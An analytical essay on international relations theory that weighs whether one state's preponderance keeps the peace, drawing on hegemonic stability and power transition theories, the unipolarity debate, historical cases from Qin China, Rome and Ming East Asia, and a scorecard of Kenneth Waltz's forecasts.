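Doris and Graham argue in *What Putin Fights For* that Putin and the Russian elite saw the spread of NATO and of democracy as parts of one Western effort to contain Russia's ambitions as a great power. This explains Russia's choice of targets better than NATO or democracy alone. Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, both former Soviet republics where elected governments were turning to the West. It did not attack Armenia, where only democracy had spread, or Finland, where only NATO had. With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence. If their explanation is right, enlargement did contribute to the war, but more by threatening Russia's claim over Ukraine than by threatening its safety.

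NATO also tried to reassure Russia through practical measures. The number of American troops in Europe fell from more than 300,000 at the end of the Cold War to fewer than 80,000 by 2013, and NATO sent battalion-sized combat units to Poland and the Baltic states only in 2017, after Russia had taken Crimea. In January 2022 the United States offered to let Russia verify that its missile-defence bases in Poland and Romania held no cruise missiles capable of striking Russian territory. Russia invaded Ukraine within a month. Such measures can calm a government that fears an attack, but they don't satisfy one that wants to regain control of its neighbour.

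America's failure to reassure Russia in the 1990s is better evidence for Waltz's argument than anything that happened under Putin. Yeltsin had been elected, had helped to dissolve the Soviet empire and wanted Clinton's friendship. He had little reason to fear a democratic Poland. Yet after years of friendly explanations from Washington, he still called his agreement with NATO a forced step.

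## Whether one state's preponderance keeps the peace

Yeltsin accepted an agreement he disliked because Russia was too weak to refuse it. Some scholars see weakness like Russia's as a cause of peace. They argue that war among the strongest states is least likely when one is far ahead, because no other state then tries to take its place, and most likely when a rival has almost caught up. If they are right, balanced power can be more dangerous than the unbalanced power that worried Waltz.

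### Leadership as a public good

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger developed one version of this idea to explain why the depression of the 1930s was so severe. In *The World in Depression* (1973) he argued that an open world economy needs a leading country that will bear more than its share of the costs. *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, by his former student DeLong, says such a country provides an open market, credit, coordination and emergency loans. Britain did this until 1913 and the United States after 1945, but between the wars Britain was no longer able to lead and the United States was not yet willing. Congress raised American tariffs in 1930. When a large Austrian bank failed in 1931 and the panic spread to Germany and Britain, no country lent enough to stop it. Governments then protected themselves with tariffs and devaluations, which hurt other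 countries.

Political scientists turned this into hegemonic stability theory, which treats order as a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they pay for it. Suppose safe sea lanes are worth $100 billion a year to the world's traders and cost $20 billion to patrol. A country with a tenth of world trade would gain only $10 billion, so it would not fund the patrols by itself. A country with a quarter of world trade would gain $25 billion and could sensibly pay the whole bill. But three countries with a tenth each would together gain $30 billion, so they could also fund the patrols if they trusted one another to contribute. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions could sustain this kind of cooperation after the leader had declined.

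The historical evidence for the theory is not strong. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a survey of the older research, quotes Timothy McKeown's judgement that the theory predicts poorly. McKeown suggested that countries open their markets when the world is prosperous and close them in depressions. Scholars also disagree so much about when each leading state was dominant that almost any good decade can be counted in the theory's favour. Kindleberger dates British leadership from 1815 to 1913, the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein ended it in 1873, and DeLong thinks Britain became a hegemon only after 1870.

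Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to war in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, a government tries to change the international order only if it expects to gain more than it loses. While the dominant state is far ahead, other states expect to lose more by challenging it, so they live with its rules. But economies grow at different rates, and eventually another state becomes strong enough to demand new rules. Gilpin thought that a great war had usually settled such disputes, and that the winner then wrote the new rules.

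Britain's record gives this theory little support. European great powers fought one another in the Crimea in the 1850s and again in 1859, 1866 and 1870. Britain joined the first of these wars and did not prevent the others. A defender of the theory can reply that Britain led in trade and at sea but never on land. In his chapter of Ikenberry's collection, the political scientist William Wohlforth notes that earlier leading states were either great naval and commercial powers or great land powers, never both. This reply is fair, but it leaves the United States as the only modern example of full preponderance.

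Most leading states also had to fight for their position. Wallerstein linked Dutch leadership to the wars of 1618–48, British leadership to those of 1792–1815 and American leadership to those of 1914–45. Anyone who credits a leader with keeping the peace should also count the war that made it the leader. The United States became the only great power in 1991 without such a war, so the period after the Cold War is an unusually favourable case for the theory.

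### Why a rival's rise may lead to war

A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in 1958. He pictured the world's states as a pyramid with one dominant country at the top. In his theory, a major war is most likely when a challenger is dissatisfied with the existing order and has reached rough parity with the leader, which researchers conventionally take to mean 80 to 120 percent of the leader's power. A much weaker challenger would expect to lose, and a satisfied one would have little reason to fight.

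Balance-of-power theorists expect parity to keep the peace because neither side can be confident of winning. They disagree with those who think preponderance keeps the peace partly about how governments behave when they are uncertain. A cautious government with an even chance of victory will probably stay at peace, but one that badly wants change or overrates its army may fight.

Parity can arrive within a generation. Suppose that a challenger has 40 percent of the leader's power and grows by 6 percent a year while the leader grows by 2 percent. After *t* years the ratio between them is

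0.40 × (1.06 / 1.02)ᵗ.

The challenger reaches 80 percent after about 18 years, draws level after about 24 and reaches 120 percent after about 29, so it spends roughly ten and a half years in the dangerous range. If the leader slowed the challenger's growth to 4 percent, the challenger would need about 36 years to reach 80 percent, but it would then spend about 21 years in the dangerous range. Holding a rival back postpones the danger but makes it last longer, and it could also make the rival more dissatisfied.

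Dissatisfaction is the hardest part of the theory to test. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war, and the theory's supporters explain that the Americans were broadly content with the British order. But in 1895 Washington threatened Britain over Venezuela's border with British Guiana, and an observer that year could reasonably have called the United States dissatisfied. Unless researchers measure dissatisfaction before they know the outcome, they can explain every peaceful transition by saying the challenger must have been satisfied.

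### Tests of parity and preponderance

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using the national product of the leading states between 1860 and 1975. They found no major war between contenders in the four cases where one was clearly stronger, or in the six where the two were equal but neither was overtaking the other. In the ten cases where one was overtaking the other, they found five wars. This fits the theory, but half of the overtakings were peaceful, five wars are few, and pairs that fight in the same world war are not independent evidence.

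In 1992, Stuart Bremer studied a much larger sample, with about 200,000 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. He found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger than the other. Preponderance mattered less than whether the two states were neighbours, whether they were allies, and whether they had advanced economies or democratic governments. The result seems to count against Waltz, but such data count it as peace when a weak state gives in to a threat, so they don't measure how safe the weak states were.

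Neither study shows whether the world as a whole is more peaceful when one state is far ahead. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey examined this in 1972 by measuring how concentrated power was among the major powers. Their index divides the standard deviation of the states' shares of power by its largest possible value, so it is 0 if all the shares are equal and 1 if one state has everything. In the nineteenth century, major powers fought more when power was more concentrated, but in the twentieth they fought less. Because the relationship reversed, it supports neither the claim that preponderance keeps the peace nor the claim that balance does.

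Charles Doran and Wes Parsons thought that changes in a state's relative power mattered more than its level. They fitted curves to the relative power of nine great powers since 1815 and examined 77 cases in which a major power started a war. These wars were more likely to become extensive if they began at a critical point on the curve, especially when the state's rise or decline was changing pace. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* treats the result with some scepticism because parts of the method were ad hoc.

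The results also depend on how researchers measure power. Many use an index that gives equal weight to total population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, military spending and military personnel. By this index, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the early 1970s. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Soviet national product never reached half the American level. The Cold War therefore counts against the theory if power is measured by the index, because the transition was peaceful, but supports it if power is measured by national product, because the United States stayed preponderant. In 2019 Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that the ratio of two states' scores on the index predicted the winner of a dispute between them barely better than guesswork.

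Whether China has entered the dangerous range also depends on the measure. At market exchange rates, its economy reached about three quarters the size of the American one in 2021 and has since fallen further behind, so it has not quite entered the range. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy overtook the American one in the mid-2010s and has since passed 120 percent of its size. Brooks (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, looks at more than economic size and puts the United States "safely above China". The theory's supporters cannot use it to warn of a war with China until they agree on the measure.

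Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino raised a more basic objection in 2009, finding that transitions among great powers were rare and were more often the result of wars than their cause. I think the statistical record gives modest support to the view that equal rivals fight more often than unequal ones, and much less to the view that a single leading state keeps the peace among other states.

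### Wohlforth's case for a peaceful unipolarity

Most realists in the 1990s expected American dominance to be short and troubled. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that it was durable and peaceful. In 1990 only the Soviet Union had been strong enough to compete with the United States for world leadership, and its collapse left no challenger. He thought fear of American enmity kept other powers from balancing against the United States and also gave them a reason not to start a war.

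He also argued that American power reduced rivalry among the other major powers. The United States had the means to settle their disputes and an interest in doing so, and once it took a side there was little doubt who would win. Countries under its protection had less reason to arm against their neighbours.

Military budgets in the late 1990s fit this argument. According to Wohlforth's 2002 chapter, the seven largest powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Japan) together spent about $515 billion in 1995 and $495 billion in 2000, at constant prices. Chinese spending rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, but the others did not respond with a general build-up.

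Part of Wohlforth's argument is true by definition, because great powers cannot fight one another if there is only one. His more interesting claim is that Russia, China, India and other strong states will also stay at peace with the leader and with each other. Unipolarity can be only part of the explanation for this peace, because some of it predates American dominance. American and Chinese forces have not fought a war against each other since 1953, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought one during the Cold War. Nuclear weapons were probably a major reason for that earlier peace.

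### Monteiro's wars with defiant weak states

Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* that Wohlforth had focused on the strongest states and neglected the wars that a dominant state fights with weak ones. He calls a country a major power if it could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war, and he includes every nuclear-armed state other than the United States. He calls the remaining countries minor powers, which the dominant state could defeat.

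Most minor powers go along with the dominant state. A few refuse, often because it has allied itself with a neighbour they have quarrelled with. When there are two or more great powers, a defiant state can look for a patron. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Monteiro calls lacking a patron in this way "extreme self-help". A state in this position tries to build up its own defences, and nuclear weapons are the most attractive option because they would permanently protect it from invasion.

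The dominant state then has a reason to attack before the weaker state's nuclear weapons are ready, even if it only wants to preserve the existing order. Those weapons would end its ability to coerce the weaker state and might encourage others to build their own. The dominant state demands that the weaker state stop. Agreeing would leave the weaker state defenceless, while refusing still gives it some chance of surviving a war. War can therefore follow even though neither side is acting on impulse, as in the theory of the Iraq war that Monteiro later published with Alexandre Debs.

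A war can also begin because a weak state misjudges what the dominant state will tolerate. Monteiro thinks this happened when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and when Serbia continued its violence in Kosovo in 1999. Each war then gives other defiant governments a reason to acquire nuclear weapons quickly. About two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons.

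Monteiro predicts that if the United States instead gave up its alliances and brought its forces home, it would fight fewer wars, but major powers elsewhere might fight more. The United States has never tried this, so nobody can test the prediction. His theory is also difficult to refute, because it predicts some kind of war under every strategy.

Monteiro counts the United States as at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011. The table gives his comparison with earlier periods. A great-power year is one year for one great power, so a year with six great powers counts as six. The last row divides his war totals by calendar years instead.

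| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars between states involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

Unipolarity is by far the most warlike system by Monteiro's measures, which show how often a typical great power fights. Counting by calendar year is more useful for judging how often the rest of the world sees a great power go to war. On that count, wars involving a great power were most common when there were several great powers and least common when there were two, with unipolarity in between.

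The rise from 16 to 59 percent also exaggerates how much American conduct changed. The United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, so it was at war in 13 of the 44 years of the bipolar period, or 30 percent. The average for that period is only 16 percent because the Soviet Union fought very few wars against other states. The American share roughly doubled, from 30 to 59 percent, much as the rate of American interventions did. From 1990 to 2000 the United States was at war in only two of the eleven years, for the liberation of Kuwait and the bombing of Serbia. The other 11 of its 13 years at war after the bipolar period came in 2001 or later.

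Wohlforth (2012) called Monteiro's measures a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". He added that both wars soon became struggles against insurgents, which a theory about relations between states does not easily explain. He considered unipolarity "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period.", citing the number of wars, the number of deaths and the chance that any one person would die in organised violence. These are better measures of how peaceful the world is than the number of years one country spends at war, but they have since worsened. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more deaths from organised violence in 2022 than in any year since 1994, mainly because of the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine. This counts against Wohlforth only if the world was still unipolar at that point.

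Other critics question Monteiro's mechanism. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, argues that the process by which small conflicts draw in larger powers is no longer adversarial. The Kosovo war partly supports this. Serbia hoped that Russia would make NATO stop the bombing, but Russia eventually pressed Serbia to accept NATO's terms. That pressure helped end the war, but it gave little reassurance to weak states that needed a protector.

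### Safer for the strong, more dangerous for the weak

Wohlforth and Monteiro partly agree, despite their opposing titles. Monteiro accepts that rivalry for world leadership disappears under unipolarity and that most states will not resist the leader. Wohlforth concedes that his 1999 argument did not cover conflicts between strong and weak states. Unipolarity can therefore reduce the risk of war between the United States and Russia while increasing the risk of an American attack on a country like Iraq.

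A rough calculation shows why someone might accept that bargain. Suppose that preponderance causes one additional war every ten years, and that each kills 300,000 people, about as many as the violence in Iraq killed directly. That is 30,000 deaths a year. If a war between great powers would kill 50 million, preponderance saves lives as long as it lowers the yearly chance of such a war by more than 0.06 percentage points, or about one in 1,700. No historical record is long enough for anyone to detect so small a difference. Preponderance would also harm and protect different people, since Iraqis would suffer much of the harm while Europeans and Americans became safer.

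Strong states have not been entirely at peace either. In May 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, India discovered Pakistani forces on its side of the line in Kashmir. Both countries had nuclear weapons and were major powers by Monteiro's definition. Their war ended in July after President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw. Monteiro thinks a dominant state busy with one war has less capacity to prevent others, but Pakistan had planned the operation years before. Clinton's role in ending the war supports Wohlforth at least as much as the episode supports Monteiro.

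Weak states were not necessarily safer when the great powers checked one another. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* reports Albert Bergesen's finding that colonial expansion slowed from 1820 to 1870, resumed from 1870 to 1945 and slowed again after 1945. He linked expansion to instability among the leading states. In the 1880s and 1890s, rival European governments divided most of Africa among themselves, partly to keep territory from one another. Support from patrons could also make a war worse, as in Korea and Vietnam, where it kept both sides fighting. But British leadership did not protect every weak state. Britain attacked China in 1839 and annexed the Punjab in 1849, both during Bergesen's first period of slower expansion.

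Even the safety of strong states depends partly on what the dominant state decides to do. In 1999 Wohlforth saw American withdrawal as the main threat to the peace he described, and in 2012 he accepted that the dominant state's choice to provide security abroad had to be part of the explanation for that peace. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro thinks the United States can keep its military lead if it stays engaged abroad and accommodates China's economic growth, but that this strategy will lead it into frequent wars. He had earlier suggested that the burden of such wars might turn American voters against the strategy. Both the countries that depend on American power to restrain their neighbours and those that fear it therefore have to trust future American governments, whether to stay engaged or to hold back.

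## When balancing failed and empires formed

Waltz did not expect other countries to depend on one state's goodwill for long. "Hegemony leads to balance," he wrote in 1993, and he thought this had held "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". An essay published by Oxford University Press (2019) points out that he drew this conclusion from Europe and the global system that grew out of it. He did mention China in the Warring States era as a place where competition had produced similar behaviour, but that era ended in 221 BCE, when one state finished conquering the others.

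### Eight studies beyond modern Europe

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collected eight studies of older or non-European systems to see whether Waltz's generalisation held there. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reported the joint results, which cover more than 2,000 years. Two of the eight studies concern Rome, so the table has seven rows.

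| System | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria and its neighbours | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated most of the Middle East, then collapsed |
| Greek city-states and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Northern India | c. 600–232 BCE | One kingdom, Magadha, built an empire over most of India |
| China | 656–221 BCE | Qin conquered every rival |
| The Mediterranean | Mainly from c. 200 BCE | Rome absorbed the other powers |
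| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, and Spain conquered both |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China stood far above its neighbours but mostly left them to govern themselves |

The editors counted a system as balanced if it had two or more great powers, and as unbalanced if one state was the only great power or dominated most of the others. They defined hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, so a state could be a hegemon in one region and have equals elsewhere. They counted an action as balancing only if it was meant to check a state that might dominate the whole system. A king who joined that state against a troublesome neighbour was bandwagoning, even if the alliance seemed sensible to him.

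The studies found no general tendency towards balance. Potential victims sometimes formed alliances or copied the leader's methods, but in most of the cases one state came to dominate anyway. The editors also counted balanced and unbalanced systems by decade across most of known international history and found them about equally common.

Eight studies is a small sample, and the result also depends on where one draws a system's borders. Rome dominated the Mediterranean but never conquered the Parthian Empire to its east. Someone who treated the two empires as parts of one system could call that system balanced. The editors answer that almost every empire has had independent neighbours, so a standard that strict would make every system in history anarchic.

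There is also evidence that weaker states outside Europe did combine. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin 2024) compares three systems with three great powers each, one in the Hellenistic world and two in China after the Han dynasty, and finds that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. Both Chinese systems still ended in unification, in 280 and 589 CE. Waltz could therefore be right that states face pressure to balance, even if he was wrong to expect balances of power to result.

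### How Qin conquered the Warring States

For about three centuries the Chinese states behaved much as Waltz would have expected. Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, describes how coalitions, internal division or overreach weakened Chu, Jin, Wu, Wei and Qi after each had grown strong. Qin, on the western edge, was one of the weaker great powers for most of that time. Between 419 and 385 BCE it lost valuable land along the Yellow River to Wei.

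In 356 BCE Qin began to reform itself, borrowing many of its methods from Wei. It removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit. Prefectures, counties, townships and villages gave the court a chain of command that reached individual households. Qin granted land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence and conscripted him. Soldiers could earn land and servants by winning, and risked torture or death if they deserted.

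Waltz would call this internal balancing, but Qin used it for conquest. By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE, or about one every 27 years. Between 356 and 221 BCE, it started 51 of the 95 such wars, or more than one every three years.

Qin relied on deception as much as on its army. In 341 its commander invited Wei's commander to peace talks and captured him. In 312 Qin faced an alliance between Chu and Qi, the two strongest states of the time. It offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* was a little under half a kilometre) to break with Qi. When he did, Qin gave him only six *li*. The furious king launched two badly planned attacks, lost both and had to give up 600 *li* of his own.

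Qin used bribery to remove generals it could not defeat. After two years of failing to overcome Zhao, it paid officials at Zhao's court to have the commander dismissed, and in 260 it crushed the army he had led. In 247 an alliance under a single Wei general drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and no effective alliance against Qin formed again.

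Qin's 51 wars provoked only eight allied responses, but three of the eight alliances defeated it. That is a good record against a state that won 50 of the 56 great-power wars it started or had to fight off. States may have joined mainly when the odds looked favourable, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well alliances worked. Still, it suggests that balancing could work in China and that the other states tried it too rarely. They were often busy attacking one another, as they did in 27 of the 95 wars. By 257 Qin held about half the territory in the system, and between 230 and 221 it conquered the six remaining states one at a time.

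### How Rome was invited into Greece

Rome expanded into the eastern Mediterranean in a different way, which the historian Arthur Eckstein describes in his chapter of the book by Kaufman and colleagues. Three Greek-ruled kingdoms had kept a rough balance of power there: Macedon, the Seleucid Empire in Asia and Ptolemaic Egypt. In 204 BCE the king of Egypt died and a small child succeeded him. Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king, Antiochus III, then agreed to divide Egypt's possessions between them.

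The smaller states had good reason to be afraid. Rhodes and Pergamum fought Philip in 201 and sent envoys to Rome, which had just defeated Carthage and was the strongest power in the western Mediterranean. Rome seemed less threatening than Philip because it was farther away, as Walt's theory would predict. Rome beat Philip in 197 and withdrew its army from Greece three years later. When Antiochus moved into Greece, Rome defeated him too. After that, no power in the region could match Rome.

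The Greek states balanced against the nearest danger, and in doing so helped a greater power dominate the whole system. This is hard to call a blunder, because some of them might have lost their independence sooner if they had faced Philip and Antiochus alone.

Eckstein argues that Rome was no more aggressive than its rivals, since all of them lived in a violent anarchy and fought constantly. He thinks Rome stood out for its ability to win over and make use of those it defeated. It turned many defeated Italian communities into allies that supplied soldiers, and gave some of their people citizenship. The Greek historian Polybius put the number of men available to Rome in 225 BCE at more than 700,000. Nine years later the Carthaginian general Hannibal killed perhaps 50,000 Roman and allied soldiers in one day at Cannae, and Rome raised new armies. The historian William Harris had argued in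 1979 that Rome was unusually warlike, because its aristocrats needed victories for their careers. Eckstein's view fits Waltz's better because it suggests that any state in Rome's position would have fought as often, whereas Harris's makes Rome's character part of the explanation.

### Why the victims did not combine

Resisting a conqueror helps every state it might attack next, so each state has an incentive to leave the fighting to others, which is called buck-passing. Suppose that six states each value their independence at 100. Each state that joins an alliance lowers the risk of conquest for all six by 10 percentage points, but joining imposes a burden worth 15 on that state. A state gains only 10 from its own decision to join, so it stays out, even though each state would be 45 better off if all six joined. Zhang Yi, a diplomat who worked for Qin, explained the problem to Qin's king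 by saying that "even blood brothers fight over money."

Zhao is a good example of a state that failed to balance against Qin. It reformed its army in 307 BCE and created a strong cavalry, but used it to conquer a smaller neighbour and expand to the north. In 279 Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu without being attacked from behind. Zhao agreed, and seventeen years later Qin attacked it.

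States also failed to recognise the most dangerous power in time. Qi was the leading state from 341 BCE and Qin caught up with it only around 288, so a government that feared the strongest state would have focused on Qi. In 284 an alliance crushed Qi, which removed the only state able to hold Qin back. Hui thinks Qin became an unmistakable threat only then, when most of the other states were already too weak to copy its reforms. Balancing can therefore fail even when states follow Waltz's logic, because defeating the strongest state can remove the main obstacle to another state's rise.

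Whether a conqueror can use what it takes matters just as much. A conqueror might start with 30 units of power while the other states have 70 between them. If it conquers a state with 10 units and can use all of them, the ratio becomes 40 to 60, and a second such conquest makes it 50 to 50. If it can use only a fifth of what it takes, it is still slightly behind after three such conquests, at 36 to 40. The remaining states then have more time to notice the danger and agree on a response.

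In 853 BCE, about a dozen rulers led by the king of Damascus fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria and checked its advance. Assyrian kings of that period collected tribute from distant territories but often could not hold them. A century later, Tiglath-Pileser III instead put conquered lands under governors and deported many of their people. He conquered Damascus in 732 BCE.

Good administration can help a country defend itself, but it can also make the country easier to annex. A state that cannot raise taxes or troops is weak in war, and the states Qin conquered mobilised less effectively than Qin did. But they already had working bureaucracies, so Qin could turn them into prefectures and counties without building a new government in each.

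### Why Europe was different

Charles V, Louis XIV and Napoleon all failed to unite Europe under one ruler. Hui argues that their own weakness was much of the reason. The French kings and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices. These measures paid for the next campaign but left them close to bankruptcy, and unpaid troops mutinied. They could win battles but could not hold or exploit much of what they won. The historian Paul Kennedy compared the two sides to "punch-drunk boxers", each too exhausted to finish the other.

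Revolutionary France changed this by introducing conscription, national taxes and promotion on merit. By 1810 Napoleon was close to uniting the continent, but he still depended on other states. About half of the 600,000 men he gathered to invade Russia in 1812 came from allies, several of which then changed sides. Qin raised 600,000 men from its own population to invade Chu, even though all the Warring States together had roughly 20 million people and France alone had about 25 million. Napoleon also could not slaughter defeated armies as Qin did, because he might need them in his next war. France's revolution had alarmed other governments from the beginning, whereas Qin's reforms seemed similar to what its neighbours were already doing.

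Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of European history and found that great powers often formed coalitions against a state that threatened to dominate the continent. But they also found that coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when its navy was stronger, and that great powers allied with it more often than against it.

Levy and Thompson begin their explanation with what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a border, seize land and replace a government. A navy can blockade a coast or close a market, but cannot by itself occupy Paris or Moscow. The leading sea power is usually also the leading trading nation, as the Netherlands was in the seventeenth century and Britain was later, and it wants trade more than territory. Other great powers may resent its wealth, but they can also profit from its trade or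 use its help against a neighbour. Levy and Thompson quote Norman Angell, a British writer who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism". Angell answered that British sea power did not interfere with other countries' social and political freedom.

One exception was the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain, the strongest naval power. France wanted to weaken an old rival, and Levy and Thompson accept that maritime states threaten one another more than they threaten land powers. If they are right about the general pattern, Waltz applied a rule that worked on the European continent to the United States, whose power was mainly at sea and in the air. That would make the absence of a coalition against the United States much less surprising.

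Levy and Thompson describe how great powers saw the leading navy, but weaker peoples had a different experience. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, to control the world's supply of nutmeg. It killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. No European coalition formed to defend them, since the conquest threatened no great power's territory. People in Delft and Banda could therefore have disagreed about whether Dutch sea power was benign, and each been right about their own safety.

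### What happened to the conquered

Failures of balancing show that a state can become dominant, but Waltz's warning is about what it does afterwards. Rome's treatment of Carthage is the harshest example. Under a peace treaty of 201 BCE, Carthage kept its city and laws but gave up its overseas territories and all but ten warships. It also agreed to pay an indemnity over fifty years and not to fight without Rome's permission. Rome could have demanded more, and the settlement lasted half a century.

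During those years Rome's ally Numidia kept taking Carthaginian land, and Roman arbitrators usually sided with Numidia. When Carthage fought back, around 150, Rome treated this as a breach of the treaty. The Carthaginians had already surrendered hostages and then their weapons when the Roman consuls told them to abandon the city and settle at least ten miles from the sea. They refused. Rome took the city in 146 after a three-year siege, destroyed it and sold about 50,000 survivors into slavery.

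This is close to what Waltz feared. The Romans who made peace in 201 could not bind those who governed two generations later, and the treaty had left Carthage unable to defend itself. Rome's motives are less clear. Some Romans feared that a rich Carthage would become a rival again, and Polybius reports that Greeks disagreed about whether Rome had acted from prudence or a new lust for domination. According to the biographer Plutarch, the Roman senator Scipio Nasica wanted to preserve Carthage because fear of it would discipline the Roman people. This is an early version of the case for a counterweight, though Plutarch wrote more than two centuries later and the argument may partly reflect hindsight.

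Even Rome's friends were not safe. Rhodes had helped to bring Rome into Greece, but in 168 it tried to mediate in Rome's last war with Macedon. Rome punished Rhodes by taking most of its mainland territory and opening a duty-free port on the island of Delos. Rhodian envoys complained that their harbour revenue had fallen from a million drachmas to 150,000. Thirty years earlier, before Philip was defeated, Rome had needed Rhodes too much to treat it like this.

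Qin's record is harder to use as evidence. Its armies killed huge numbers of defeated soldiers so that other states could not recover. Ancient historians claim that they killed about 400,000 men of Zhao after the victory of 260, though that figure is probably exaggerated. More importantly, Qin still had rivals at the time, and the killings were part of how it beat them. They show how brutal competition between states can be at least as much as they show the danger of having no competitor.

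The years after 221 are a fairer test. The king of Qin, now the First Emperor, imposed heavy taxes and forced labour on the conquered populations and sent armies to several new frontiers. Hui observes that the balance of power no longer constrained Qin by then, but the rising cost of expansion still did. People who faced starvation or death if they obeyed had little to lose by rebelling. Revolts spread soon after the emperor died in 210, and the dynasty collapsed in 206, fifteen years after its final victory. This fits Waltz's expectation that dominant states exhaust themselves. But the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire using much of Qin's administrative system, so Qin's collapse did not restore the independence of the six states it had conquered.

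Some conquered peoples fared better. In 212 CE Rome gave citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of its empire, and many provinces had by then enjoyed long periods without war. These benefits came long after Rome had destroyed Carthage, but they show that an empire's treatment of its subjects can improve even when no outside power forces it to.

### China and its neighbours

The best evidence against the claim that states generally abuse unbalanced power comes from the political scientist David Kang, who wrote the East Asian chapter for Kaufman and colleagues. His later book *East Asia Before the West* (2010) reports only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. China was much larger than the others throughout. Korea and Vietnam sent tribute and acknowledged the Chinese emperor's higher rank, and in return they traded with China and ran their own affairs. Kang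 thinks they accepted this hierarchy partly because they shared Chinese ideas about government and status, and because China wanted deference more than land. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, China sent an army to help the Koreans.

The other war on Kang's list began in 1406, when the Ming dynasty invaded Vietnam. It annexed the country the following year and ruled it for two decades, until a rebellion drove the Chinese out. China's later restraint towards Vietnam may have owed as much to that defeat as to shared values. Kang's count of wars also depends on which peoples it includes. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Dzungars, a Mongol people in Central Asia, and killed a large part of the population. The Dzungars did not belong to the group of states that shared Chinese ideas about government.

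China was also more constrained than its size suggests. Mongols captured a Ming emperor in battle in 1449, and the Manchus conquered all of China in the seventeenth century, after forcing Korea to submit. A government that worried about its northern frontier had good reason to keep Korea friendly. Kang's long peace is therefore strong evidence that a much larger state can live peacefully beside smaller ones, but weaker evidence about how a state behaves when no one can threaten it.

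Waltz could answer the world-history studies by saying that balancing is a tendency, not a law. But if balanced and unbalanced systems have been about equally common, the tendency is too weak for a threatened country to count on help. This weakens his prediction but makes his warning more serious, because an abusive dominant state would be only a temporary problem if a balance reliably returned. Carthage had no ally strong enough to save it in 149 BC, and the six Chinese states never regained their independence. Korea's long periods of safety beside China show that such outcomes are not inevitable, but that safety depended heavily on the choices of Chinese governments.

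## Whether the end of American unipolarity bore out the prediction

The older record gives little reason to expect that a balance will always return. But in 1993 and 2000 Waltz also published specific forecasts about the United States, and we can now compare most of them with events. In 1964 he had predicted that the bipolar system would last until the end of the century, and he was wrong by only nine years.

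### Scoring the forecasts

In 1993 Waltz expected three new great powers within ten or twenty years: Japan, China, and either Germany or a united Western Europe. He thought the United States would stay ahead of them for some time. By 2000 he expected the main movement away from unipolarity to come in Asia and called it "all-but-inevitable". The table compares his forecasts with the situation in late 2026.

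| Forecast | Made in | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would become a great power, within ten years if well governed | 1993 | It did, but after closer to twenty years | Right, but late |
| Japan would arm and very probably acquire nuclear weapons | 1993 and 2000 | Rearming since 2022, without nuclear weapons | Half right |
| Germany would very probably acquire nuclear weapons | 1993 | It has none of its own | Wrong |
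| Europe would count for little unless Germany led a coalition | 2000 | Rich, but dependent on American protection | Mostly right |
| Russia and China would draw together | 2000 | Close partners without a defence alliance | Right |
| American efforts to stay dominant would hasten a new balance | 2000 | Some Chinese arming followed American actions | Doubtful |
| Several new great powers would emerge, chiefly in Asia | 1993 and 2000 | One new great power, in Asia | Half right |

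Waltz's best forecast was about China. According to the World Bank figure he used, China's output in 1990 was about $365 billion, roughly 6 percent of American output. In 2000 he thought China could keep growing at 7 to 9 percent a year for another decade or more, and it grew at about 10 percent. His timing was less accurate. In 2003, ten years after the first forecast, China's economy was about a seventh the size of the American one and its navy had no aircraft carrier. By 2013 it had a carrier and its economy was more than half as large.

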